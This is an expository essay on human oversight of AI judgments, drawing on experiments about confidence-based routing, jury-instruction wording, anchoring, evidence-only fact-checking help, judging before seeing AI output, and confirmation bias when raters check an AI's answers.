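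Suppose the AI estimates that a statement has probability *x* of being true. Its estimates are calibrated, meaning that 70 percent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 really are true. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate will be right. The AI should then decide whenever

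max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*),

and a person should decide the other cases. An organisation can use this rule without knowing why people respond to the AI as they do. It only has to measure how often they are right at each level of *x*.

Agarwal and colleagues measured this in July 2024 with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate and could search the web. They did better than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62 percent of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI.

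In a second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No estimate for the statement | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
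| People decide every case | One of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | No estimate for the statement | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. When people decided every case, showing them the AI's estimate raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them the estimate added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The cases left to people had estimates near 0.5, which give little information.

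An organisation that routes cases well can hide the AI's verdict from its raters and lose almost nothing in accuracy. The raters who decide the uncertain cases would then form their own view instead of anchoring on the AI's. The experiment didn't vary how anyone explained the criterion, so it can't show whether these raters would have benefited from help understanding it.

People did worse more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. According to a model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the data, correcting the overconfidence would have added 1.7 points to participants' accuracy, while correcting the distrust would have added only 0.1. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29 percent were true.

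The share of cases left to people depends heavily on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the newer model was right 86.4 percent of the time on its own. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and their contribution to overall accuracy fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. Even these lower figures may overstate the need for people, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

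Routing is harder to justify when the criterion itself is in doubt. Calibration requires a set of cases with known answers, and for the dosing rule only the author can supply them. If the organisation instead calibrated the AI on verdicts from raters who all took the narrow reading, the AI would learn to confidently pass replies that give a range by body weight. None of the 80 such replies in the earlier example would reach a person, so the people who might have noticed the systematic misreading would not see them.

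A single probability also mixes two kinds of doubt. The AI might give the spoonful reply a probability of 0.5 because it can't tell whether "a boy of about that size" refers to the father's son. It might give the original reply the same probability because it knows what the reply contains but not which reading of the rule the author wants. A careful rater can help with the first kind of doubt, but only the author can resolve the second.

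An organisation could separate the two by having the AI judge every case once under each permissible reading. If the AI is confident and the verdicts agree, it can decide the case. If it is unsure of the facts, the case goes to a rater. If the verdicts differ, as they would for the father's conversation, the case goes to the author. This works only for readings somebody has already thought of, so people would still have to read a random sample of the cases the AI decides.

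## Whether explaining a rule changes verdicts on the same facts

Supporters and critics of AI rule explanation disagree partly about whether an explanation only corrects misreadings or also changes how strictly a rater judges. Researchers can test this by giving raters the same facts with different explanations. When He et al. did this with AI models, the models changed many of their verdicts. The closest experiments on people come from jury research, since judges have to explain the law to jurors.

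### Fourteen words at the end of an instruction

In an American criminal trial, the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Many judges explain this standard and then add that jurors should look for the truth. In Wisconsin, the standard instruction was to give the defendant the benefit of every reasonable doubt, but it ended with the words "you are not to search for doubt. You are to search for the truth." Defendants argued that this lowered the standard of proof, because a juror who is only looking for the truth might convict whenever the government's story seems slightly more likely than the defendant's. Appeals courts usually answered that jurors would follow the rest of the instruction.

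*Truth or Doubt?* (Cicchini and White, 2016) tested that assumption. Cicchini, a criminal defence lawyer, and White, a psychologist, recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and used the answers of 298. Everyone read the same invented case, in which a man was accused of touching a fifteen-year-old over the clothing for sexual gratification. They read a 625-word summary of testimony from the child, the child's mother and the defendant, followed by the lawyers' closing arguments. The case had no eyewitness or physical evidence. Cicchini and White then randomly assigned each person one of three instructions.

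| Instruction | Guilty votes | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt explained | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| Reasonable doubt explained, then the order to search for truth, not doubt | 29 of 100 | 29% |
| The order to search for truth, not doubt, with no mention of reasonable doubt | 29 of 98 | 29.6% |

If the wording made no difference, a gap this large between the first two groups would occur by chance in about 3 percent of such experiments (*p* = 0.028). Jurors who read the 269-word explanation of reasonable doubt and then the extra words convicted about as often as jurors who never read the explanation.

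Jurors in all three groups were about equally sure of their verdicts, at roughly 7 on a 10-point scale. An organisation therefore couldn't rely on its raters' reported confidence to detect this kind of influence.

In a second experiment, Cicchini and White, in *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, kept the extra words but changed nearly everything else. The new case was an alleged sexual assault between adults at a party. The evidence of guilt was stronger, since the accuser had gone to the police immediately and the defendant admitted taking drugs that day and having once been untruthful about something else. The explanation of reasonable doubt was only 94 words long, and there were no closing arguments. Of the 124 people who read the explanation alone, 28 (22.6 percent) voted to convict, compared with 41 of the 124 (33.1 percent) who read it with the extra words.

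The reported *p*-value of 0.033 is one-tailed, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.065, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The first experiment's *p*-value matches a two-tailed test. Pooling the two experiments gives a rise of about 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

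### What the jurors thought the instruction meant

After the verdict, jurors in the second experiment chose between two summaries of the judge's instruction. According to the correct one, they must not convict if they had a reasonable doubt. According to the other, they could convict despite a reasonable doubt if their search for the truth showed the defendant was guilty. Fifteen percent of jurors who had read the standard instruction chose the incorrect summary, compared with 28 percent of those who had read the extra words. Jurors who chose the incorrect summary had convicted 54 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others.

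Cicchini and White conclude that the extra words led jurors to misunderstand the standard and that the misunderstanding led to guilty votes. This is probably part of the explanation, but the effect seems too small to be all of it. If the share of jurors who misunderstand the standard rises by 13 percentage points, and a misunderstanding raises the chance of a guilty vote by 33 points, convictions should rise by 0.13 × 0.33, or about 4 points, but they rose by 10.5.

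The question was also imperfect. It came after the verdict, so some jurors may have picked the summary that justified their vote. The incorrect summary also mentioned a search for the truth, which only one group had read about, so some of that group may have chosen it because it sounded familiar. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate understanding. Grixoni et al. (2025), in *Reading or Listening Between the Lines*, tested 60 students on jury instructions and found that correct answers did not always reflect correct interpretations.

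### Objections to the experiments

In *State v. Trammell* (2019), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the instruction and declined to rely on either experiment. It objected that social scientists had not peer-reviewed the work and that each experiment used only one case. It also noted that participants read a summary without attending a trial or deliberating, that their attention was not monitored, and that those in the first experiment were not screened for bias. But two concurring justices asked the state's committee on jury instructions to consider changing the wording, according to On Point's *SCOW rejects challenges to JI-140*.

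Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Random assignment should spread biased people about evenly, and people who skim the instructions would tend to shrink the difference between groups. The written format is a more serious problem, because two short sentences probably stand out more at the end of a brief text than after days of testimony. But Cicchini and White point out that real jurors may hear the order to search for the truth up to five times, from both the judge and the prosecutor.

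The lack of deliberation matters for trials, since jurors might correct one another's misunderstandings. Cicchini and White think deliberation is unlikely to change the pattern, because the initial majority usually prevails. The lack of deliberation matters less for AI oversight, where raters often work alone.

Another criticism is that the studies did not isolate which words had the effect. *A Criticism of the Cicchini and White Studies* (2017) accepts that the instruction is flawed, but notes that everyone who read "you are not to search for doubt" also read "you are to search for the truth". It mainly suspects the order not to search for doubt, because that contradicts the juror's duty to give the defendant the benefit of any doubt. Two more groups, each reading only one of the sentences, could have shown which one had the effect.

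The answer would affect how an organisation vets explanations of its rules. A careful author could catch a contradiction in an explanation by reading it, but would find it much harder to notice in advance that a harmless-sounding phrase such as "search for the truth" makes people more willing to convict.

### How an explanation can move a threshold

A simple model shows how wording can change verdicts when the evidence stays the same. Suppose that each juror forms an impression *x* of how strong the evidence is and convicts if *x* is above a threshold *t*. If jurors' impressions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share who convict is

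*P*(guilty) = 1 − Φ((*t* − μ) / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

The first experiment's conviction rates then give the position of the threshold for each group:

1. After the standard instruction, 16 percent convicted, so 84 percent of impressions fell below the threshold. Since Φ(0.99) = 0.84, the threshold was 0.99 standard deviations above the average impression.
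2. With the extra words, 29 percent convicted, so 71 percent fell below it. Since Φ(0.55) = 0.71, the threshold was 0.55 standard deviations above the average.
3. The threshold therefore dropped by 0.99 − 0.55 = 0.44 standard deviations.

The same calculation for the second experiment gives 0.75 − 0.44 = 0.31. Both estimates are rough. The first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8, so the two experiments are consistent.

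The same drop has very different effects on different cases, as the next table shows.

| Conviction rate before the threshold drops | Rate after a drop of 0.44 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 16% | 29% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% |

An explanation that lowers the threshold will therefore affect close cases most. For the dosing rule, *x* could be how individualized a reply seems to the rater. A reply about the history of aspirin falls so far below any sensible threshold that no explanation is likely to make it a violation. The reply to the father is much closer to the threshold, so a slightly stricter explanation could make it a violation.

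Using several raters doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same explanation. Suppose three raters judge a case independently and the majority decides. If each rater's chance of voting "violates" rises from 16 to 29 percent, the chance of a majority for "violates" rises from about 7 to 20 percent.

The model can't show whether the threshold moved. The conviction rate depends only on the distance between *t* and μ, so the extra words could instead have made the same evidence seem 0.44 standard deviations stronger. An experiment by Kassin and Wrightsman (1979), described in a Temple Law School article, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Mock jurors who learned about reasonable doubt before hearing the evidence were more likely to acquit than those who learned about it afterwards. If the explanation only set a threshold, its timing shouldn't matter much. Perhaps the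 jurors who heard it first listened more sceptically, although those who heard it last may already have made up their minds.

The effect condition rules out both kinds of change, unless the explanation is correcting a misreading.

### Leaving the rule unexplained

A juror who gets no explanation still has to get a threshold from somewhere else, so these results don't necessarily justify explaining as little as possible.

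*Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?* (2018), a post on Cicchini's blog The Legal Watchdog, summarises a later study in which he and White gave mock jurors one of three standards of proof. Some received reasonable doubt with no definition. The others received one of the two lower standards that American courts use in civil cases, "clear and convincing evidence" or "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not). Conviction rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Nearly everyone either thought that less than 60 percent of the evidence favoured the government and acquitted, or thought that more than 65 percent did and convicted.

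This fits the threshold model, with most jurors using a threshold between 60 and 65 percent, but they may instead have chosen percentages to match their verdicts. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* cites earlier research that found people interpret the undefined standard in widely varying ways, so other jurors might not share this threshold. Either way, when a court leaves the standard undefined, jurors set the threshold themselves and may set it well below what the law intends.

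The way a rule is explained can raise the threshold for conviction. The Temple article also describes an experiment in which Kerr and colleagues compared two explanations of reasonable doubt. In one, the judge said that jurors need not be absolutely sure of guilt, and in the other, that they must acquit unless they were "sure and certain" of it. The second wording led to fewer convictions. An author who wants raters to apply a rule strictly or leniently therefore has to say so and test whether the wording has that effect.

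Difficult language may also affect verdicts. Olivia Bullock, who studies the psychology of jargon, asked more than 1,000 people to imagine serving on a jury in a financial fraud case and read an expert's testimony in either technical or plainer language. According to the University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026), people who read the jargon voted guilty more often and were less certain of their own performance. Bullock's explanation is that people who struggle to process a text feel uneasy and look for something to blame. Jurors may direct this unease at the defendant, according to Braccia's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* (2026).

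Neither account gives the conviction rates needed to calculate a threshold shift and compare it with Cicchini and White's. The two versions of the testimony may also have differed in more than difficulty. In Braccia's list of replacements, "fraudulent conveyances" became "debt transfers", which removed the word "fraudulent" from testimony in a fraud case. That change alone could have made the defendant seem less guilty in the plain version.

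The jargon was also in the testimony rather than in the judge's explanation of the law, so the study provides only indirect evidence about rules. If the effect carries over to rules, a rater who struggles with a badly written dosing rule might become suspicious of the reply and mark more violations. A plain paraphrase would then change her verdicts even if it added no information about what the rule requires. The paraphrase would technically breach the effect condition, but few people would object, since she would be judging the reply instead of reacting to the rule's prose.

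### Moderators who already knew the policy

A study of content moderators found much less influence. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to decide whether posts broke the platform's policy. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts from a public research collection, 800 in each of three formats. The first format showed only the post, and the second added the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, tags marked the parts of the post that made it a violation, such as the group it attacked and the words that dehumanised that group.

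| What moderators saw with the post | Effect on time per post | Moderators who said they used it consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | 0.02 seconds slower (not significant) | 8% |
| Tags on parts of the post | 1.34 seconds faster | 60% |

Moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average, and the tags saved 7.4 percent of that time. Eighty percent of moderators said they looked at the rule's text only when in doubt, and 12 percent ignored it. Neither the tags nor the rule's text significantly changed their accuracy, which Calabrese and colleagues measured against the collection's existing labels.

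However, moderators saw the particular rule that the post was said to break, so they were reading an accusation as well as an explanation. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of explaining a rule from the effect of suggesting a verdict.

Even so, the accusation doesn't seem to have misled the moderators much. To imitate an AI system's mistakes, Calabrese and colleagues showed harmless posts, 10 percent of the total, with an explanation of a supposed violation. If the accusation had lowered the moderators' threshold, they should have wrongly condemned more of these posts, but their accuracy on them did not change significantly with either kind of help. Since each moderator judged 80 harmless posts in each format, or 2,000 judgments in total, the study would probably have detected a large effect. It could still have missed an effect limited to the few posts that moderators were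 unsure about, which were the ones where most of them read the rule.

Human annotators produced the tags, and Calabrese and colleagues edited some of them. The researchers avoided AI-generated tags because the best published model at the time scored only about 53 out of 100 at producing them. Current models are far more capable, so the finding that accurate tags save time is probably more useful now than the study's estimate of what AI could provide.

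### Why the jurors changed and the moderators did not

The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which difference matters most. The mock jurors were members of the public who applied an unfamiliar standard once. The moderators already knew their policy from applying it, and the displayed text mostly repeated what they knew. If an explanation changes verdicts by changing how people understand a rule, it should have little effect on people who already know the rule well.

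The rules also differed. "Reasonable doubt" concerns how much evidence is enough, so explaining it directly affects the threshold. A hate speech policy describes types of content, and experienced moderators have already settled many of its borderline questions through practice. The dosing rule is in between because it contains no standard of proof, but a rater still has to decide how closely a reply must fit one patient before it counts as individual.

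The extra words in the jury instruction also included an order that conflicted with what jurors had just read. The Snapchat moderators saw only a restatement of their policy, which gave them no reason to become stricter or more lenient. People also have to understand new information for it to change their verdicts. When Cicchini and White named a lower standard of proof, conviction rates did not change significantly, probably because the names meant little to the jurors.

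Finally, the mock jurors all judged a single case that reasonable people could decide either way, and the threshold model predicts large effects in such cases. The moderators judged hundreds of posts, some of them obvious, so averaging across posts could have hidden a change on the difficult ones.

These differences suggest that a rule explanation will influence a rater most when she doesn't yet have a settled understanding of the rule and the case is close. New raters often lack that understanding, and so do experienced ones whenever the rule changes. A moderator who has ignored a policy's text for a year has to read it again after a revision, and if an AI summarizes the changes, she will be relying on that summary when it can influence her most.

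None of these experiments tested a rule explanation written by an AI. Calabrese and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2023) gave online workers explanations of particular posts, generated by GPT-3, an early language model. Incorrect explanations could change the workers' minds about whether a post was hateful. But the explanations included reasoning about the post itself, so the workers were responding to the AI's judgment of the case as well as to its account of what hate speech means.

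## Whether withholding the AI's verdict stops its influence

Evidence-only help is meant to keep an AI's judgment of a case from influencing people by hiding its conclusions and showing them only the sources it found. This prevents a rater from copying the AI's verdict, but it may not remove the AI's influence. If seeing a verdict influences a rater by drawing her attention to certain facts, the AI's selection of sources could do the same even with the verdict hidden.

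### Anchors that carry no information

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for their best estimate. Although the number was unrelated to the answer, people who had seen 10 estimated 25 percent and people who had seen 65 estimated 45 percent (described in Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026).

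Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, found the same effect among legal professionals. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes the experiments in more detail. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random. Those who saw the higher demand gave higher sentences. In another, junior lawyers determined the demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. Most of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but their sentences still moved towards it.

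The effect can be large. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges estimated damages for a serious injury. Some first ruled on a motion claiming that the case fell below the $75,000 minimum for federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion.

According to Englich, people anchor just as strongly when they are motivated to be accurate or have been warned about the effect. Experience doesn't help either. In her studies, experienced judges gave sentences as biased as those of junior lawyers, but were more certain of them.

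But AI advice has had less effect in real courts than these experiments might suggest. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the only randomised field trial they found, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without it. The 70 percent doesn't measure influence, since judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway.

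Researchers disagree about why anchors work. Some think people start from the anchor and adjust too little, and others think the number itself stays in mind. If either is right, hiding the number should remove the effect. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack favour another explanation, that the number changes which facts people think about. In their last experiment, people who had seen a high sentencing demand found incriminating arguments easier to bring to mind. If this explanation is right, evidence-only help could have the same effect without giving a number, because the AI selects the facts.

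### The DeepMind fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested evidence-only help on 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

The researchers then trained a fact-checking model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence.

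The model alone was right 87.7 percent of the time. People recruited online, with no special training in fact-checking, were right 75.1 percent of the time without help. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of the unaided raters was right 71.3 percent of the time.

The main experiment compared ten conditions, with about 72 different people in each. One group saw no model output, eight saw different parts of it, and the last saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-turn debate. Everyone could search the web. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences in three of the conditions.

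| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent figure is calculated from the other two in its row. The paper gives two figures for unaided accuracy, 69.3 percent in a chart caption and 67.3 percent in the appendix. The lower figure is probably correct because it fits the split between sentences the AI got right and wrong.

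Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but when it was wrong, raters over-relied on it and did much worse than they would have alone. Showing the overall verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, though to a lesser degree.

The researchers found no statistically significant over-reliance when raters saw the AI's reasoning without a verdict, or a verdict alone. But all of these estimates were in the direction of harm, and the largest was a drop in accuracy of about eight percentage points on sentences the AI got wrong. The study therefore doesn't show that hiding the verdict is safe if the reasoning stays visible.

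Debate had no detectable effect in either direction. Raters who saw it were right 64.9 percent of the time, and they did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Raters who saw only search results, without selected quotations, also did about as well as unaided raters. Both groups may have ignored the help. The debate condition had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

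Evidence-only help was the only form that significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023), but this result is fairly weak. The researchers compared nine forms of help with the unaided group. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value that low would still be about 19 percent. Evidence-only help was also not significantly better than most of the other forms. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is better established (*p* < 0.001 on the sentences the AI got wrong).

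The researchers also offered raters double pay for an hour's work if they reached 80 percent accuracy. Raters still over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts, which agrees with the finding that motivation doesn't weaken anchors. With the bonus, raters with evidence-only help were right 72.4 percent of the time and unaided raters 68.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Routing the uncertain cases, and what practice changed

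Jain and colleagues combined this help with routing by confidence. The AI decided the 1,638 sentences on which its confidence was above 62 percent, and people decided the other 280 by majority vote. If *a* is the AI's accuracy on its share and *b* is the people's accuracy on theirs, the combined accuracy is

0.854*a* + 0.146*b*.

The published figures imply that *a* was about 92.4 percent. With unaided raters, *b* was 71.3 percent and the combined accuracy was 89.3 percent. In a later round with evidence-only help, *b* rose to 84.5 percent and the combined accuracy to 91.3 percent. Both combined accuracies were significantly higher than the AI's 87.7 percent, and they differed from each other by about 37 sentences.

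Some of that gain probably came from practice. The researchers had opened the later round to people who had taken part before, so the raters with evidence were more experienced than the unaided raters. In a third round, where everyone came from the more experienced pool, routing with unaided raters reached 90.3 percent, and evidence-only help raised this only to 90.5 percent.

By the third round, individual raters without help were right on 74.1 percent of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3 percent. Evidence-only help no longer made a significant difference. The fullest help, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent (*p* = 0.004). As raters improved, they had less to gain from the AI's correct verdicts, but its mistakes could still mislead them. An organisation that tests an assistant on new recruits could therefore choose one that makes its experienced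 raters less accurate.

The researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the combined figures may be slightly too high. They also counted the AI's help as wrong whenever its verdict was wrong, although the quotations beneath a wrong verdict could still be accurate and useful. This may partly explain why evidence-only help did no harm on those sentences.

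### A rubric that nobody varied

Every rater in the study used the same rubric, explained the same way. The ten conditions differed only in the help raters got with the facts, so the results can't show whether help with the rubric would have changed verdicts or been safer than help with the facts.

The rubric needed more interpretation than a choice between true and false. Raters could mark a sentence "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" or not in need of checking. For scoring, the researchers counted every category except "accurate" as inaccurate. The scoring therefore treated a rater who marked a sentence "unsupported" as agreeing with one who marked it "disputed", even if they had read the same sources and differed only about what the categories meant.

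The merging could also make a disagreement about the rubric look like a factual mistake. The instructions counted a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. A rater who searched carefully and found nothing for or against a claim could therefore mark it "accurate", but the name of another category suggests "unsupported". Two raters who agreed about the evidence could choose different labels, and one would be scored as wrong. Explaining the rubric might have settled which label to use, but the experiment had no condition that tested this.

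### Judging before or after seeing the AI's output

Another way to limit an AI's influence is to show its verdict only after the rater has formed her own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each person judged three invented criminal cases after reading seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

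One group saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it, then gave a personal judgment with the rating hidden. The other group gave a personal judgment before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed the rating.

| Share of people who were accurate | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment in the case where the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Personal judgments in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
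| Response to the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's mistake but also left them without its correct ratings. The middle row can't be compared directly with the others because it required people to get two cases right. If their success in each was independent, about 59 percent of those who judged first and 79 percent of those who saw the AI first would have been right in a typical one of those two cases. Averaged over all three cases, the groups' accuracy would then be about 62 and 65 percent. So neither order was clearly better overall with an AI that was right two times out of three.

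The benefit of judging first also shrank once people saw the wrong rating. Accuracy in the group that judged first fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent, no longer significantly different from the other group's. An organisation that wants independent verdicts therefore has to keep a record of the first one, because raters who can revise their verdicts after seeing the AI's output can lose much of that benefit.

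Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as inaccurate. So the wrong rating made people unsure more often than it made them agree blindly, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites the experiment as evidence of blind agreement. Raters who must choose between "violates" and "does not violate" have no middle option, so the experiment can't show which they would choose when unsure.

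Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. They also removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so the correct verdict should have been obvious. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who saw the rating first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the group that judged first was also more accurate.

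Other experiments suggest that people can keep an early judgment after seeing the AI's advice. In a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's estimate, and changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was right 68 percent of the time. Predicting first or knowing the algorithm's accuracy could have made them less willing to change their minds. Agudo and colleagues, by contrast, told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy.

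### Law students who used AI for the rule before they saw the facts

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota comes closer to testing help with rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, the law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz randomly divided about 100 second- and third-year law students into two groups. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks, which concerned restrictions attached to movable goods (servitudes on personal property).

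1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo explaining a rule, its elements and its exceptions. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about the law, without AI or notes.
3. Everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's situation, which was new to them. They could consult their first memo but could not use AI.
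4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini's help.

In the first task, students who used AI wrote memos that were 50 to 70 percent better, and they finished faster, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better in the third task, when nobody had AI. In the last task, AI often improved weaker drafts, but some of the stronger ones became worse.

The first three tasks resemble an arrangement where an AI explains the rule and a person applies it. Gemini helped the students with the law before they received the client's facts, so its help could not reflect those facts, and the students then applied the rule without it. In the last task, Gemini worked on a draft that already contained the student's reasoning about the case. The results therefore give some support to using AI early to explain the rule, and more carefully once someone has formed a judgment.

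But the trial doesn't show why the early help worked. Schwarcz told Law360 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*) that AI had given students a stronger understanding of the legal framework. They also had better notes, their AI-assisted memos, to consult while applying the rule. In the test without notes, early AI use did not reduce comprehension, according to accounts of the study, which is a weaker finding than improved comprehension.

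The early group also used AI at the end, so the comparison was not simply between early and late help. The graders scored the quality of memos that had to present arguments on both sides. A student could write an excellent memo while leaning towards whichever side the AI's explanation made easier to argue, so we can't tell from the scores whether the help met the effect condition.

### Confirmation bias after the AI has answered

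Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that checking an AI's answer against other sources can make anchoring worse. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". After reading it, they stated their probabilities again. They gave a final judgment after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

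The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73 percent of the time, those without it 74 percent, and GPT-4 75 percent. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39 percent of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Some said they decided the AI was probably right because they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

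Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search turns up nothing against an answer, but the average result was not. For someone who reasons correctly from a piece of evidence *e*,

log odds after research = log odds before research + log [*P*(*e* | AI right) / *P*(*e* | AI wrong)].

If she knows how likely each kind of evidence is when the AI is right and when it is wrong, the last term must average zero or less across the cases where the AI is wrong. Her research will sometimes mislead her, but on average it should lower her log odds that a wrong answer is right, and in the experiment they rose instead.

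Still, the experiment had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and the sources people found might have led them to the same mistakes anyway. The experiment shows that research failed to correct the AI's errors, but not how much of this failure was due to seeing the AI's answer first.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, whereas the original result had seemed to show that people could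 catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

Harder questions could also have caused both the longer conversations and the mistakes, so the numbers don't prove that people simply deferred. But deference alone could explain the original result. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 60. If the model is right on 70 percent of each group, the pair gets 82 right, compared with 70 for the model alone, even though the person hasn't checked any of the model's answers. The method would stop working once the model could correctly answer every question the person could.

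Oversight experiments should therefore compare a method with accepting the AI's answer every time. In many of the consultancy conditions used to test debate, people who always defer to the AI score only 50 percent. Deferring is harder to beat in real rating work, because the AI is usually right much more often. The DeepMind raters did beat it on the 280 uncertain sentences, where accepting the AI's verdict would have given only 60.5 percent. Over all 1,918 sentences, no group of raters did better than the AI alone.

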